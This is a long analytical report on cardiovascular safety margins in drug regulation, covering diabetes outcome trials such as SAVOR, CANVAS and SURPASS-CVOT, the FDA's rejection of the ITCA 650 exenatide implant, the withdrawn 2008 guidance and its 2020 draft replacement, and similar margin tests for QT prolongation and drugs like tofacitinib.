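LEADER's benefit was spread more evenly across outcomes, with hazard ratios of 0.86 for heart attack, 0.86 for stroke and 0.78 for cardiovascular death. *The long-term cardiovascular safety and efficacy of glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) receptor agonists* lists 219 cardiovascular deaths on liraglutide and 278 on placebo, and 381 deaths from any cause on liraglutide and 447 on placebo. The difference in deaths from any cause is about one fewer for every 71 patients treated for just under four years.

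Investigators tried to keep blood sugar similar in both groups by adjusting patients' other drugs, so that any difference in outcomes would come from the drug being tested. They only partly succeeded. In EXSCEL, HbA1c was about half a percentage point lower on exenatide than on placebo, and weight and blood pressure were also slightly lower. The trials therefore give good evidence that some of these drugs protect the heart, but much weaker evidence about how they do it.

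EXSCEL's confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 1.00 (P = 0.06 for benefit), so exenatide most likely has a modest cardiovascular benefit that the trial could not quite establish. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists*, a review, treats this inconclusive result as a negative one and concludes that exenatide gives no additional cardiovascular benefit. The 2008 rule was written to prevent a similar mistake, reading inconclusive evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

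Two trials tested semaglutide as a daily pill. PIONEER 6, which the sponsor ran before approval, had only 137 events. With that few, a trial can exclude a hazard ratio of 1.3 only if the observed ratio is below about 0.93, and in PIONEER 6 it was 0.79. There were 23 deaths on the drug and 45 on placebo, but too few events to show a reduction in MACE. SOUL, published in 2025, followed 9,650 patients and showed a reduction in MACE, with a hazard ratio of 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96).

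These results changed how doctors treat the disease. The American and European diabetes associations used to recommend starting treatment with metformin. Their 2022 consensus report instead recommends choosing the first drug according to whether the patient has cardiovascular or kidney disease. By 2023 the FDA had allowed the makers of liraglutide, injected semaglutide and dulaglutide to market them for reducing MACE in patients at high risk.

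### Harms outside MACE

Heart failure was the clearest cardiac harm in the rosiglitazone evidence, yet the 2008 guidance did not require committees to count it. SAVOR-TIMI 53 found a hazard ratio for saxagliptin of 1.00 for MACE but 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) for hospital admission for heart failure.

The width of that interval implies about 520 admissions, roughly 290 on saxagliptin and 230 on placebo, or three or four extra admissions per 1,000 patients a year. The drug would still have passed if heart failure had been added to MACE. Even if no patient had both kinds of event, the totals would have been about 900 on saxagliptin and 840 on placebo, a ratio of 1.07 with an upper bound near 1.18. The excess was visible only because the investigators reported heart failure separately.

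SAVOR could detect saxagliptin's 27% increase in heart failure partly because the trial was so large. EXAMINE, the alogliptin trial, recorded only about half as many MACE events. Its hazard ratio for heart failure was similar, at 1.19, but the confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 1.58. If alogliptin also raised heart failure by 27%, a trial of EXAMINE's size had less than a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. FDA reviewers noted in 2018 that nobody knows whether a longer EXAMINE would have reached the same conclusion as SAVOR. The agency had added heart failure warnings to both drugs' labels in 2016.

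The ratio for heart failure was lower for two other drugs in the class, at 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) for sitagliptin in TECOS and 0.90 (0.74 to 1.08) for linagliptin in CARMELINA. Saxagliptin may raise the risk when the others don't, or SAVOR's estimate may be too high, as the most striking of many secondary results often is. With a P-value of 0.007, SAVOR's finding can't be dismissed, but it isn't conclusive.

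The sponsor had already unblinded part of the CANVAS data for its application. The trial found an increase in amputations that hardly anyone had expected. Patients on canagliflozin had 6.3 amputations per 1,000 patient-years, mostly of toes or the front of the foot, compared with 3.4 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.97, 95% CI 1.41 to 2.75). Canagliflozin also prevented 4.6 major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE) per 1,000 patient-years, so patients and doctors had to weigh that benefit against the risk of amputation.

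EMPA-REG OUTCOME found no such excess with empagliflozin. The FDA's reviewers cautioned that the two trials had recorded amputations differently and that patients in CANVAS had taken the drug for longer, so the difference could come from the drugs or from the trials. The agency put a boxed warning about amputations on canagliflozin in 2017. CREDENCE, a later trial in patients with kidney disease, found a ratio of 1.11 for amputations, and the FDA removed the boxed warning in 2020. But the upper bound in CREDENCE was 1.56, so canagliflozin would have failed the kind of margin test for amputations that it had passed for heart attacks.

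### The implant that excluded 1.8

ITCA 650 is a small pump that a clinician places under the skin of the abdomen, where it releases exenatide for three months at a starting dose and then for six months at a time. Exenatide was already sold as an injection, but the sponsor, Intarcia, hoped patients who dislike or forget injections would do better with an implant.

Intarcia followed the FDA's advice on how to meet the 2008 guidance. It planned to collect at least 124 adjudicated events across three trials, most of them in FREEDOM (also known as FREEDOM-CVO), which enrolled patients at high cardiovascular risk. Its main analysis pooled the three trials and counted unstable angina as an event. FDA reviewers ran several other analyses.

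| Analysis | Events on ITCA 650 | Events on comparator | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Excludes 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three trials, four-component MACE | 96 | 85 | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.50) | Yes |
| FREEDOM, four-component MACE | 95 | 79 | 1.21 (0.90 to 1.63) | Yes |
| FREEDOM, three-component MACE | 85 | 69 | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.70) | Yes |
| FREEDOM, three-component MACE, on treatment only | 73 | 56 | 1.36 (0.96 to 1.92) | No |

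On the planned analysis, the implant fell in the rule's middle band, where the FDA could approve a drug and order a larger trial afterwards. According to FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal To Refuse To Approve a New Drug* (2024), Intarcia argued that the agency's drug center had earlier accepted that the hazard ratio was not definitive and would not justify refusal, as long as the company completed a trial after approval.

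The reviewers answered that the 2008 guidance had told sponsors to consider the estimate as well as the bound, and that every planned analysis of MACE put the estimate above 1.0. The other GLP-1 trials had also changed expectations. By 2023 the FDA expected a drug of this class to have a ratio between 0.8 and 0.9, and the reviewers called FREEDOM's result an outlier. In a trial of FREEDOM's size, a drug with no effect on the heart would produce a ratio of 1.24 or higher about one time in eleven, while a drug with the class's average ratio of 0.87 would do so about one time in seventy.

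That argument is good but not overwhelming. The FDA compared nine GLP-1 trials, and the chance that at least one of them would have a result this bad by luck alone is about one in eight. The agency also pointed to patients aged 65 or over, who had 41 events on the implant and 22 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.88, interval 1.12 to 3.15). That leaves 44 events on the implant and 47 on placebo among younger patients, which is no excess, and subgroup results like this often fail to replicate.

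The device's uneven release of the drug gave the reviewers a better reason to believe in the harm. In laboratory tests, some pumps released 180% more drug one day and 60% less the next. Intarcia proposed to accept devices that released between 2 and 120 micrograms on a given day, although the intended dose was 60 micrograms. A surge of exenatide can cause vomiting and diarrhoea, which can lead to dehydration and kidney damage. In the core trials, 14 patients on the implant had serious acute kidney injury, compared with 4 in the comparison groups, and 11 of the 14 had stomach or bowel symptoms first. Weekly injections of the same drug had not caused this imbalance.

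The FDA refused the application in 2017 and again in 2020. After a long dispute, its advisory panel met in September 2023 and voted 19 to 0 that Intarcia had not shown the benefits outweighed the risks. Members were uneasy about an estimate above 1 and wanted further study before approval. They also noted that patients could choose other drugs that lower cardiovascular risk. The agency issued its final refusal in August 2024, saying the company had not shown that the product was safe.

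The kidney injuries and erratic dosing also counted heavily, so the case does not show that a ratio of 1.24 alone would keep a drug off the market. It does show a weakness of a fixed margin against placebo, which does not account for the other treatments available. The weekly exenatide injection, which was already on sale, had a ratio of 0.91. If the FDA had approved the implant and its true ratio were 1.24, a patient who switched to it from the injection would have faced about 36% more risk.

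### SURPASS-CVOT and a margin of 1.05

Once several diabetes drugs had been shown to protect the heart, sponsors found placebo trials harder to justify. *Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy of medications* (McGuire, D'Alessio and colleagues, 2022) points out that patients assigned to placebo would have to go without a GLP-1 drug for years. Doctors would also probably give that group more of the other protective drugs, which would make the new drug look worse than it is. Several members of the team work for Eli Lilly, which makes both drugs in the trial they describe.

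SURPASS-CVOT compared tirzepatide, a weekly injection that acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, GIP, with dulaglutide, which had beaten placebo in REWIND. The trial had to answer two questions at once: whether tirzepatide was about as good as dulaglutide, and whether it would have beaten a placebo that nobody in the trial received. Because dulaglutide has a known effect, the designers could calculate M1, the ceiling on the margin that safety trials against placebo lack:

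1. They pooled six placebo trials of GLP-1 drugs, using only patients who already had cardiovascular disease. The typical hazard ratio was 0.85, and the cautious end of the range was 0.95.
2. They took 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05, as the margin. If dulaglutide cuts risk by at least 5%, a drug whose ratio against dulaglutide is below 1.05 should still be better than placebo.
3. They planned for 1,600 events.

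A margin that tight makes the word "noninferiority" misleading. With 1,600 events, tirzepatide could pass only if the observed ratio was about 0.95 or lower. A drug exactly as good as dulaglutide would have passed about one time in six. The trial had roughly 90% power only because its designers assumed that tirzepatide was 10% better. Under the same assumption, a trial designed to show superiority would have needed 3,786 events and about 100,000 patient-years, so using the margin cut the trial's size by more than half.

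The trial enrolled 13,299 patients with cardiovascular disease. MACE occurred in 12.2% of those on tirzepatide and 13.1% of those on dulaglutide, according to *Type 2 diabetes and the cardio–renal–metabolic syndrome*. The hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95.3% interval from 0.83 to 1.01. Tirzepatide was noninferior to dulaglutide, but the trial did not show that it was better.

The 1.05 margin is open to dispute. Corrao, Cosentino and Federici (2026), in *SURPASS‐CVOT and the Emerging Biology of Cardiometabolic Benefit*, report that a margin based on REWIND alone would be about 1.005, which SURPASS-CVOT's upper bound of 1.01 exceeds. The objection is stronger for the patients SURPASS-CVOT enrolled, who already had cardiovascular disease. Among such patients in REWIND, dulaglutide's ratio was 0.87 with an upper bound of 1.02, so that evidence alone would not support any margin.

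The defence of borrowing evidence from four similar drugs is that REWIND's subgroup had only 595 events, and its estimate of 0.87 is close to the 0.85 found across the class. Borrowing seems reasonable if the drugs all work in much the same way. But the designers left out ELIXA, the GLP-1 trial that found no benefit, arguing that its drug wears off within hours and that its patients had just had an acute coronary event. Those are fair reasons, but a sponsor has an interest in accepting them.

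McGuire and colleagues also wanted tirzepatide to keep at least half of dulaglutide's effect. The usual way to test this is to take the square root of the first margin, which gives a stricter margin of about 1.025. The trial's result excludes that margin too.

The remaining doubt is how well dulaglutide works today. About 30% of the patients were taking SGLT2 inhibitors and 86% were on statins, according to *GIP in Cardiovascular and Kidney Disease*. If dulaglutide adds less to these drugs than it did in REWIND, the 5% minimum is too high. The fall in deaths from any cause (hazard ratio 0.84, interval 0.75 to 0.94) makes it hard to believe that tirzepatide is no better than placebo, although that result was exploratory.

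Eli Lilly designed the trial to support a claim on the label that tirzepatide reduces cardiovascular risk. In 2022, McGuire and colleagues knew of no diabetes drug that had gained such an indication from a noninferiority trial of this kind.

### How to read a record with no failures

No completed trial in the table found a statistically significant excess of MACE, and only FREEDOM came close. The simplest explanation is that most of these drugs do not cause heart attacks or strokes. For GLP-1 drugs, the FDA's pooled ratio is 0.87 (0.83 to 0.92), even with FREEDOM included. The DPP-4 inhibitors are a clearer test because they seem to neither raise nor lower the risk of MACE. Their four placebo trials combined give a ratio of about 0.99 with an upper bound near 1.05, well below the bound any one sponsor had to meet.

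Carelessness is unlikely to explain a result that tight. If these drugs raised risk by 20%, and the extra risk ended when patients stopped treatment, patients would have had to be off the drug for three quarters of the follow-up to bring the ratio down to 1.05. The results for individual drugs are less certain. Those from SAVOR, EXAMINE, CARMELINA and ELIXA don't rule out a 10% increase in risk, which would mean about two extra events a year among 1,000 patients whose yearly risk is 2%.

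The rule may also have kept dangerous drugs out of the table, if sponsors dropped doubtful compounds before paying for an outcome trial. Nobody can count the drugs abandoned for that reason. Companies were already dropping some doubtful compounds before 2008, as the maker of muraglitazar did after an analysis with 44 events. The rule also did not deter Intarcia, which ran its trial and spent years defending the result. Deterrence probably explains some of the clean record, but there is little evidence for it.

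The trials could also have missed harms they were not built to find. The evidence on this is much better, because two of them found such harms. One of the largest trials found the excess of heart failure, which a trial of the minimum size probably would not have established. EXAMINE and ELIXA, which were short and enrolled patients with a recent acute coronary event, provide the weakest evidence on slow damage to the arteries. The FDA's reviewers could not tell whether ELIXA's results would have looked more like LEADER's if the trial had run for another year and a half.

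Longer trials are reassuring about the first five or six years of use. REWIND followed its patients for a median of 5.4 years and CAROLINA for just over six, and neither found an excess risk. But many people start these drugs in their fifties and may take them for thirty years.

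## Deciding which drugs must be tested this way

Under the 2008 guidance, the sponsor of every new drug for type 2 diabetes had to exclude the margins, even if nothing about the drug looked worrying. After ten years of trials that found no excess of heart attacks or strokes, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether this still made sense. The alternative was to require the trials only for drugs with a warning sign. That would be much cheaper, but it would rely on small trials to reveal which drugs are dangerous.

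### The October 2018 vote

When the advisory panel met, sponsors had completed outcome trials for eight drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk*. The panel's one voting question was whether sponsors should have to exclude "an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk" for every new drug that lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, "regardless of the presence or absence of a signal for cardiovascular risk" during development.

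Ten members voted yes and nine voted no. According to the FDA's minutes, some members who voted no objected to the wording about a signal. A member who wanted outcome trials only for drugs that raised concerns had to vote no, so the vote doesn't show that nine members thought cardiovascular testing was unnecessary. All 19 agreed that the FDA should simplify the guidance.

Most of the panel wanted to replace the two-step system of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 afterwards. Many members supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. A harmless drug needs about 256 events for a 90% chance of meeting a limit of 1.5, roughly twice as many as for 1.8 and fewer than half as many as for 1.3. A drug that truly raised risk by 30% would pass a trial of that size about 21% of the time, compared with 44% for the 1.8 screen. But under the two-step system nearly all such drugs would fail the later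 1.3 test, which a single limit would remove.

The members also disagreed about adjudication committees. Some thought an independent committee might be needed to screen out false events. Others worried that adjudication could bias which events the trial finds or change how investigators behave.

Members disagreed about whether one drug's result is evidence about related drugs. Most thought each drug needed its own assessment, because nobody knew how some of the drugs protected the heart. A few would have accepted evidence from the rest of the class if the new drug's own phase 2 and phase 3 trials showed nothing worrying.

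### The draft that replaced the rule

In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft asks for a minimum amount of experience with the drug, from controlled trials and their controlled extensions:

- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in phase 3, counting all doses
- at least 1,500 patients who take it for a year or more
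- at least 500 who take it for two years or more
- at least 500 with moderate or severe chronic kidney disease (stage 3 or 4)
- at least 600 with established cardiovascular disease
- at least 600 older than 65

One patient can count toward several of these minimums, so sponsors should also aim for at least 1,200 patients in at least one of the last three groups. FDA officials had already described the requirement for 1,500 patients over a year in 2008. The draft adds the two-year group and the sicker patients, and raises total exposure to about twice what the older figures implied.

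In its press release, the FDA (2020) said it no longer recommended that all sponsors "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk" for heart attacks and similar events. The draft guidance mentions excluding a degree of risk only where a particular safety concern calls for it, and gives no number. The FDA expects to identify those cases before phase 3 begins. Sponsors still have to adjudicate cardiovascular events and appoint a data monitoring committee.

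The FDA therefore adopted the position that had lost the advisory vote by one. Such votes don't bind the agency, and in its summary of the meeting it emphasized that members wanted to base post-approval trials on signals of risk instead of a "one-size-fits-all approach". The FDA also did not adopt the single limit of 1.5.

The FDA has never finalized the draft, so sponsors have now worked for more than six years with the old rule withdrawn and its replacement unfinished. In the Federal Register notice, the FDA asked for advice on basic matters, including whether to count patients or patient-years and whether adjudication needed an independent blinded committee, and it received four comments. In May 2026 its web page still marked the document as a draft and not for implementation. The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the documents planned by the FDA's drug center, does not include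 it, and none of the four topics added in July concerns diabetes (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Those lists cover new and revised drafts, so the FDA could still finalize this one without listing it.

### What 4,000 patient-years can exclude

The draft sets a minimum amount of exposure, but the width of a confidence interval depends on the number of events. The next table shows what the minimum program would yield if the comparison group had as much follow-up as the drug group.

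| Events per 100 patients a year | Events in both groups | Upper bound if the observed ratio is 1.0 | Chance that a harmless drug excludes 1.8 | Chance that a harmless drug excludes 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 1.86 | 46% | 13% |
| 1 | 80 | 1.55 | 75% | 22% |
| 2 | 160 | 1.36 | 96% | 38% |
| 3 | 240 | 1.29 | Over 99% | 53% |

A rate of about 1% a year is a reasonable guess. If patients with cardiovascular disease account for a fifth of the follow-up and have events at 4% a year, and everyone else has them at 0.5%, the overall rate is 1.2%. A program like that would record more than twice as many events as the original application for saxagliptin, liraglutide or alogliptin. Its confidence bound would usually exclude the old pre-approval limit, but seldom the final one.

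The result could be weaker, because the draft counts only patients on the new drug and sets no size for the comparison group. With a comparison group half as large and a 1% event rate, there would be 60 events and an upper bound of about 1.71. A sponsor could also meet the minimums with a low event rate and an upper bound above 1.8, and no provision in the draft makes that a failure. The draft returns to the ordinary default, in which a drug passes unless something looks wrong, although the sponsor now has to collect more data first.

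### How strong a warning sign has to be

A rule that requires testing only for suspicious drugs must define "suspicious", and the draft doesn't. The table shows how often each of three possible triggers would lead to an outcome trial in a program with 80 events split between equal groups.

| Trigger for an outcome trial | Harmless drugs sent to a trial | Drugs with a true ratio of 1.3 sent to a trial |
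|---|---|---|
| Observed ratio above 1.0 | 50% | 88% |
| Observed ratio above 1.2 | 21% | 64% |
| Statistically significant excess | 2.5% | 22% |

If the FDA waited for a statistically significant excess before requiring a trial, it would miss almost four in five drugs that raise risk by 30%. A trigger at 1.2 would catch almost two thirds of them and send about a fifth of the harmless drugs to a trial. Catching nearly nine in ten would mean sending half of the harmless drugs to a trial, which would lose much of the benefit of not testing every drug. Small programs are better at revealing large harms, such as muraglitazar's.

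The FDA hopes to identify, before phase 3, the drugs that need a risk margin, but at that stage a development program will have recorded hardly any heart attacks. Any concern about heart risk therefore has to come from indirect evidence, such as a rise in blood pressure or problems with a related drug. This evidence is useful, but it would not flag a drug that does harm through a mechanism nobody has thought of.

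### The case for testing fewer drugs

An outcome trial may cost a few hundred million dollars and takes years. The delay also affects patients, and Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Endpoints, CV Requirements Get Special Handling At FDA-Patient Meeting* reports that patient advocates asked the FDA to relax the requirement for outcome studies before approval.

Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much the better decision is worth. Decision theorists call this the expected value of information. Suppose that 500,000 people will take a drug for ten years after its trial ends, and that 2% of them would have a cardiovascular event each year without it. If the drug raises risk by 20%, it will cause 20,000 extra events. Such a drug would fail a 611-event trial 83% of the time. If one new drug in five were this harmful, a $300 million trial would prevent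 about 3,300 events on average, at roughly $90,000 each. If only one in a hundred were, it would prevent about 170, at $1.8 million each.

These are invented round numbers, based on the assumption that doctors stop prescribing a drug that fails. They still show why the FDA gave so much weight to the absence of harm in the completed trials. Each trial that finds no harm makes it less likely that the next one will find any.

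The record was less conclusive than it looked, though. If three in ten new diabetes drugs had been harmful, eight in a row would still have been safe about 6% of the time. The 18 trials that excluded both margins covered 16 drugs, and if one in six new drugs were harmful, 16 in a row would still be safe about 5% of the time. All but one of those 16 drugs belong to three classes, so the trials are good evidence about a fifth DPP-4 inhibitor but much weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way.

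### What fewer trials would miss

The best argument for the universal rule is that the trials found unexpected benefits. Seven of the 18 trials showed a reduction in MACE, and the panel credited the 2008 guidance with changing diabetes care. Sponsors might eventually have looked for these benefits without the rule, since some had planned their trials to show one. But before the EMPA-REG OUTCOME results, no company had good evidence that an outcome trial would pay for itself, and the rule required them all to run one anyway.

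This argument is weaker today. Companies know that a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor may protect the heart, so they have a commercial reason to test for it. A company that expects its drug to have no effect on the heart, or fears that it does harm, has no such reason.

Smaller programs would probably also have missed some harms, including the excess of heart failure admissions on saxagliptin. A program of the minimum size in the 2020 draft, with an equal comparison group and patients as sick as those in SAVOR-TIMI 53, would have had about 67 such admissions on the drug and 53 on placebo. It would have had about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant excess. The same calculation gives about an even chance for amputations on canagliflozin. The real chances would be lower, since most patients in a phase 3 program are healthier.

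These examples support large trials more than they support the margin, which covered only MACE. The panel had asked for more attention to heart failure, kidney disease and disease of the leg arteries. The draft partly addresses this by calling for trials to include older patients and patients with kidney disease, and a program as large as the draft calls for can at least find common problems in those patients.

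Testing every drug also produced results that doctors and regulators could compare. Most sponsors tested their drugs against placebo in high-risk patients, with nearly the same endpoint and blinded adjudication. The FDA relied on this comparability when it judged the exenatide implant against other GLP-1 drugs. If only drugs that raise safety concerns and drugs likely to show a benefit go into outcome trials, nobody will have comparable evidence on the rest.

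### The European approach

The European rule falls between the two American ones. EMA's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment or prevention* (2023), in effect since January 2024, requires every company to describe its drug's cardiovascular safety well enough for the agency to evaluate it at the time of the application. This applies especially to drugs with a new mechanism, drugs from a class whose cardiovascular safety is not yet established, and drugs whose safety profile is in question, for example because they worsen another risk factor for heart disease.

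Its section on cardiovascular safety sets no numerical margin. It refers companies to EMA's *Reflection paper on assessment of cardiovascular safety profile of medicinal products* (2016) for how to measure risk. According to FDAnews' *EMA Updates CV Safety Analysis of New Heart, Metabolic Drugs*, that paper recommends either a meta-analysis of phase 2 and phase 3 trials or a dedicated outcome trial. A company that wants to add unstable angina to the usual three events must justify this as a more sensitive way to detect harm.

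A new mechanism is a better trigger for required testing than an early excess of heart attacks, because regulators know whether a mechanism is new before anyone enrolls in a trial. This trigger also directs spending to the drugs for which more information is expected to be most valuable. But it can miss a fault specific to one drug in an established class, such as the exenatide implant's uneven dosing. Without a numerical limit, companies also have to negotiate case by case how much uncertainty is acceptable.

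### Why companies still run the trials

Companies have kept running outcome trials since the FDA withdrew the rule, mainly because of the claims a good result allows them to make. In August 2026 the FDA let Eli Lilly market tirzepatide for reducing MACE in adults with type 2 diabetes who are at high risk, based on SURPASS-CVOT, according to Eli Lilly's *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk in adults* (2026). The approval showed that a noninferiority trial against dulaglutide could earn that claim. Semaglutide is still the only GLP-1 drug in pill form with such a claim, according to Steinzor (2026), in *FDA Approves 25 mg Dose of Oral Semaglutide for Type 2 Diabetes*, so a company with a competing pill could gain from running a trial.

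The FDA can also order a trial for a particular drug. In April 2026 it approved orforglipron, a GLP-1 pill from Eli Lilly, for obesity, and required the company to study heart attacks, strokes and liver injury after approval. HealthDay's *New Weight Loss Pill Gets Approval But FDA Seeks More Safety Data* (2026) reports that the agency made no similar request when it approved a weight-loss pill containing semaglutide, an ingredient with a much longer record. Christopher McGowan, a gastroenterologist, told reporters that the order did not mean anyone had found a safety problem. The FDA seems to treat a new kind of molecule as reason enough for a trial, much as the European guideline does.

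The old margin has also stayed in use since the FDA dropped it in 2020. Lilly's ACHIEVE-4 trial compared orforglipron with insulin glargine in 2,749 people with type 2 diabetes and increased cardiovascular risk. Eli Lilly's *Lilly's oral GLP-1, Foundayo (orforglipron), demonstrated cardiovascular safety alongside sustained A1C reduction* (2026) gives the criterion for success as an upper confidence bound below 1.8. The hazard ratio for four-component MACE was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.20. The width of that interval implies about 120 events, almost exactly the number the 1.8 margin requires.

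In ACHIEVE-4, events occurred in 4.2% of patients on orforglipron and 5.0% of those on insulin over a median of two years, according to HealthDay's *EASD* (2026). The trial would also have met the 1.3 limit, although it was open-label. BioSpace's *Lilly’s Foundayo posts ‘outstanding’ diabetes data, possibly easing FDA safety concerns* suggested in April that the trial had mostly satisfied the FDA's order. That seems premature, since the FDA issued the order when it approved the drug for obesity, and everyone in the trial had diabetes. Lilly is running another outcome trial, ATTAIN-OUTCOMES, in people with obesity or overweight and existing cardiovascular or kidney disease, with or without diabetes.

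## The same rule applied to other drugs

Three years before the FDA wrote its diabetes guidance, regulators in several regions adopted a margin test for nearly every new drug, to protect patients from dangerous heart rhythms. Since 2008 the FDA and the EMA have also asked for margin tests from the makers of drugs for arthritis, anaemia, gout, asthma, low testosterone and obesity. Several of these later trials tested drugs that seemed to do harm, which was rare in the diabetes trials.

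### Ten milliseconds

The QT interval, measured on a heart tracing, is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and then reset electrically. Some drugs lengthen it, and occasionally a long interval leads to a fatal rhythm. These deaths are too rare to count in a trial before approval, so regulators use the interval, corrected for heart rate, as a warning sign. The ICH set out the test for QT lengthening in its 2005 E14 guideline.

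In a "thorough QT study", healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo or moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval. The sponsor has to show that the upper end of a two-sided 90% confidence interval for the drug's effect is below 10 milliseconds at every time measured after the dose. This allows a one-sided error of 5%, twice what the diabetes rule allows, but the drug fails if the upper end reaches 10 milliseconds at even one time point.

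*Treatment with Volanesorsen, a 2′-O-Methoxyethyl-Modified Antisense Oligonucleotide Targeting APOC3 mRNA* reports a typical pass. The drug's largest average effect was 3.0 milliseconds, ten hours after an injection, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.2. The interval is entirely above zero, so an ordinary test would count the effect as real. The study was still negative under E14 because the upper end of the interval was well below 10 milliseconds.

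Including moxifloxacin makes it much harder for a careless study to pass this test. In the volanesorsen study, the lower end of moxifloxacin's confidence interval stayed above 5 milliseconds from one to ten hours after the dose, so the study could evidently detect a small effect. If volunteers had skipped doses or technicians had misread the tracings, moxifloxacin would probably have looked harmless too, and the result would not have counted. Cardiovascular outcome trials have no such check, because nobody could ethically give patients a drug known to cause heart attacks to test whether the trial could detect the harm.

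*Single Doses up to 800 mg of E-52862* describes the thorough QT study as expensive for companies and as sensitive but not specific, meaning that it also flags drugs that would never cause a fatal heart rhythm. The ICH has revised its advice several times since 2008, and *FDA's insights* counts the acceptance of alternatives to the study among the major changes.

The main alternative is concentration-response analysis. Investigators take a blood sample with each heart tracing and fit a curve relating the drug's concentration to the change in the interval. They then check that the upper bound on the effect is below 10 milliseconds at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach. This method needs fewer volunteers than the older analysis because it uses all the measurements together instead of treating each time point separately. *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat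 Treatment* used it for a blood pressure drug. The upper bound stayed below 10 milliseconds at doses up to 32 mg, 16 times the highest dose then in use for patients with high blood pressure.

*Evaluation of clinical cardiac safety of zilurgisertib* lists other advantages. Sponsors can use data from a drug's first studies in people, and can predict the effect in patients whose blood levels of the drug are higher than those of healthy volunteers. One weakness is that the answer depends on the curve being right. Some of the smaller studies also omit moxifloxacin, which removes the check on careless work. Laboratory evidence can fill part of that gap. *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* (Lester, 2021) summarizes a 2020 draft on combining laboratory and human data to predict a drug's risk.

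E14 still applies to new drugs generally after more than twenty years, while the FDA withdrew its universal diabetes rule after about eleven. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. Most patients in an outcome trial never have an event, so the trial needs many more people than a QT study, where every volunteer supplies useful measurements.

### Outcome trials outside diabetes

The table leaves out the LIGHT and PRECISION trials, which also used margins. The vadadustat row combines the published results for American and other patients, and its event count is inferred from the confidence interval. The asthma row combines four trials.

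| Drug and condition | Margin | Events | Ratio (95% interval) | Margin excluded? | Regulatory outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tofacitinib, rheumatoid arthritis | 1.8 | 135 | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94) | No | Warnings for the whole class |
| Vadadustat, anaemia in kidney patients not on dialysis | 1.25 (FDA), 1.3 (EMA) | About 720 | About 1.16 (1.0 to 1.35) | No | FDA approval for dialysis patients only |
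| Febuxostat, gout (CARES) | 1.3 | 656 | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23, a 97% interval) | Yes | Boxed warning about deaths |
| Febuxostat, gout (FAST) | 1.3 | 413 | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.03) | Yes | Met a European requirement |
| Long-acting asthma drugs with a steroid | 2.0 | 227 | 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43) | Yes | FDA removed a boxed warning |
| Testosterone, low testosterone in men | 1.5 | 372 | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.17) | Yes | FDA removed part of a boxed warning |
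| Lorcaserin, obesity | 1.4 | 483 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.20) | Yes | Later withdrawn over cancer |

### Tofacitinib

Tofacitinib is a JAK inhibitor, a type of pill that calms an overactive immune system. After the drug went on sale, the FDA ordered a safety trial because of possible cardiovascular problems, according to *Janus Kinase Inhibitors in Rheumatoid Arthritis*. The trial, ORAL Surveillance, ran from 2014 to 2020 and enrolled 4,362 patients aged 50 or over with at least one cardiovascular risk factor. Two thirds took tofacitinib at one of two doses, and the rest injected a TNF inhibitor, an older type of immune drug.

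*Efficacy and Safety of Filgotinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients* reports 98 patients with MACE on tofacitinib and 37 on TNF inhibitors. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.91 to 1.94, includes 1.0, so the ordinary test does not show harm. *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events* explains that the upper bound exceeded the margin of 1.8 that the sponsor had agreed with regulators.

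Too few events do not fully explain the failure, because with 135 events split two to one, a harmless drug would have excluded the margin about 90% of the time. Tofacitinib also did badly on both tests for cancer, the trial's other main endpoint. There were 122 cases with tofacitinib and 42 with the comparator, and *Long-Term Cardiovascular, Thromboembolic, and Malignancy Safety of Janus Kinase (JAK) Inhibitors* gives the hazard ratio as 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09).

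The EMA's warning also covered three other JAK inhibitors, baricitinib, upadacitinib and filgotinib, which the trial had not tested. It was then up to their makers to show that these drugs were different.

The strongest criticism of the trial, made in the American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022), is that without a placebo group it cannot show whether tofacitinib raised the risk or TNF inhibitors lowered it. This matters for understanding the drug, but much less for a patient choosing between the two treatments.

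Another challenge came from STAR-RA, a study of the records of 102,263 patients. *From concept to practice* gives its hazard ratio for tofacitinib as 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23) overall, and 1.24 (0.90 to 1.69) among patients like those in the trial. The second estimate is close to the trial's 1.33, but its upper bound is below the 1.8 margin, so studies with similar estimates can get different results under the same rule. STAR-RA was not randomized, so doctors may have given the two drugs to different kinds of patients.

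The investigators had already halved the higher dose in February 2019, after the monitoring board noticed more lung clots and more deaths among patients taking it, according to *Risk of extended major adverse cardiovascular event endpoints with tofacitinib*.

### Vadadustat

Vadadustat is a pill for the anaemia that often comes with chronic kidney disease. Its sponsor compared it with darbepoetin, an injection whose label warns of heart attacks and strokes. In patients on dialysis, vadadustat was noninferior to darbepoetin on cardiovascular safety, according to *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor Stabilizers in End Stage Kidney Disease*.

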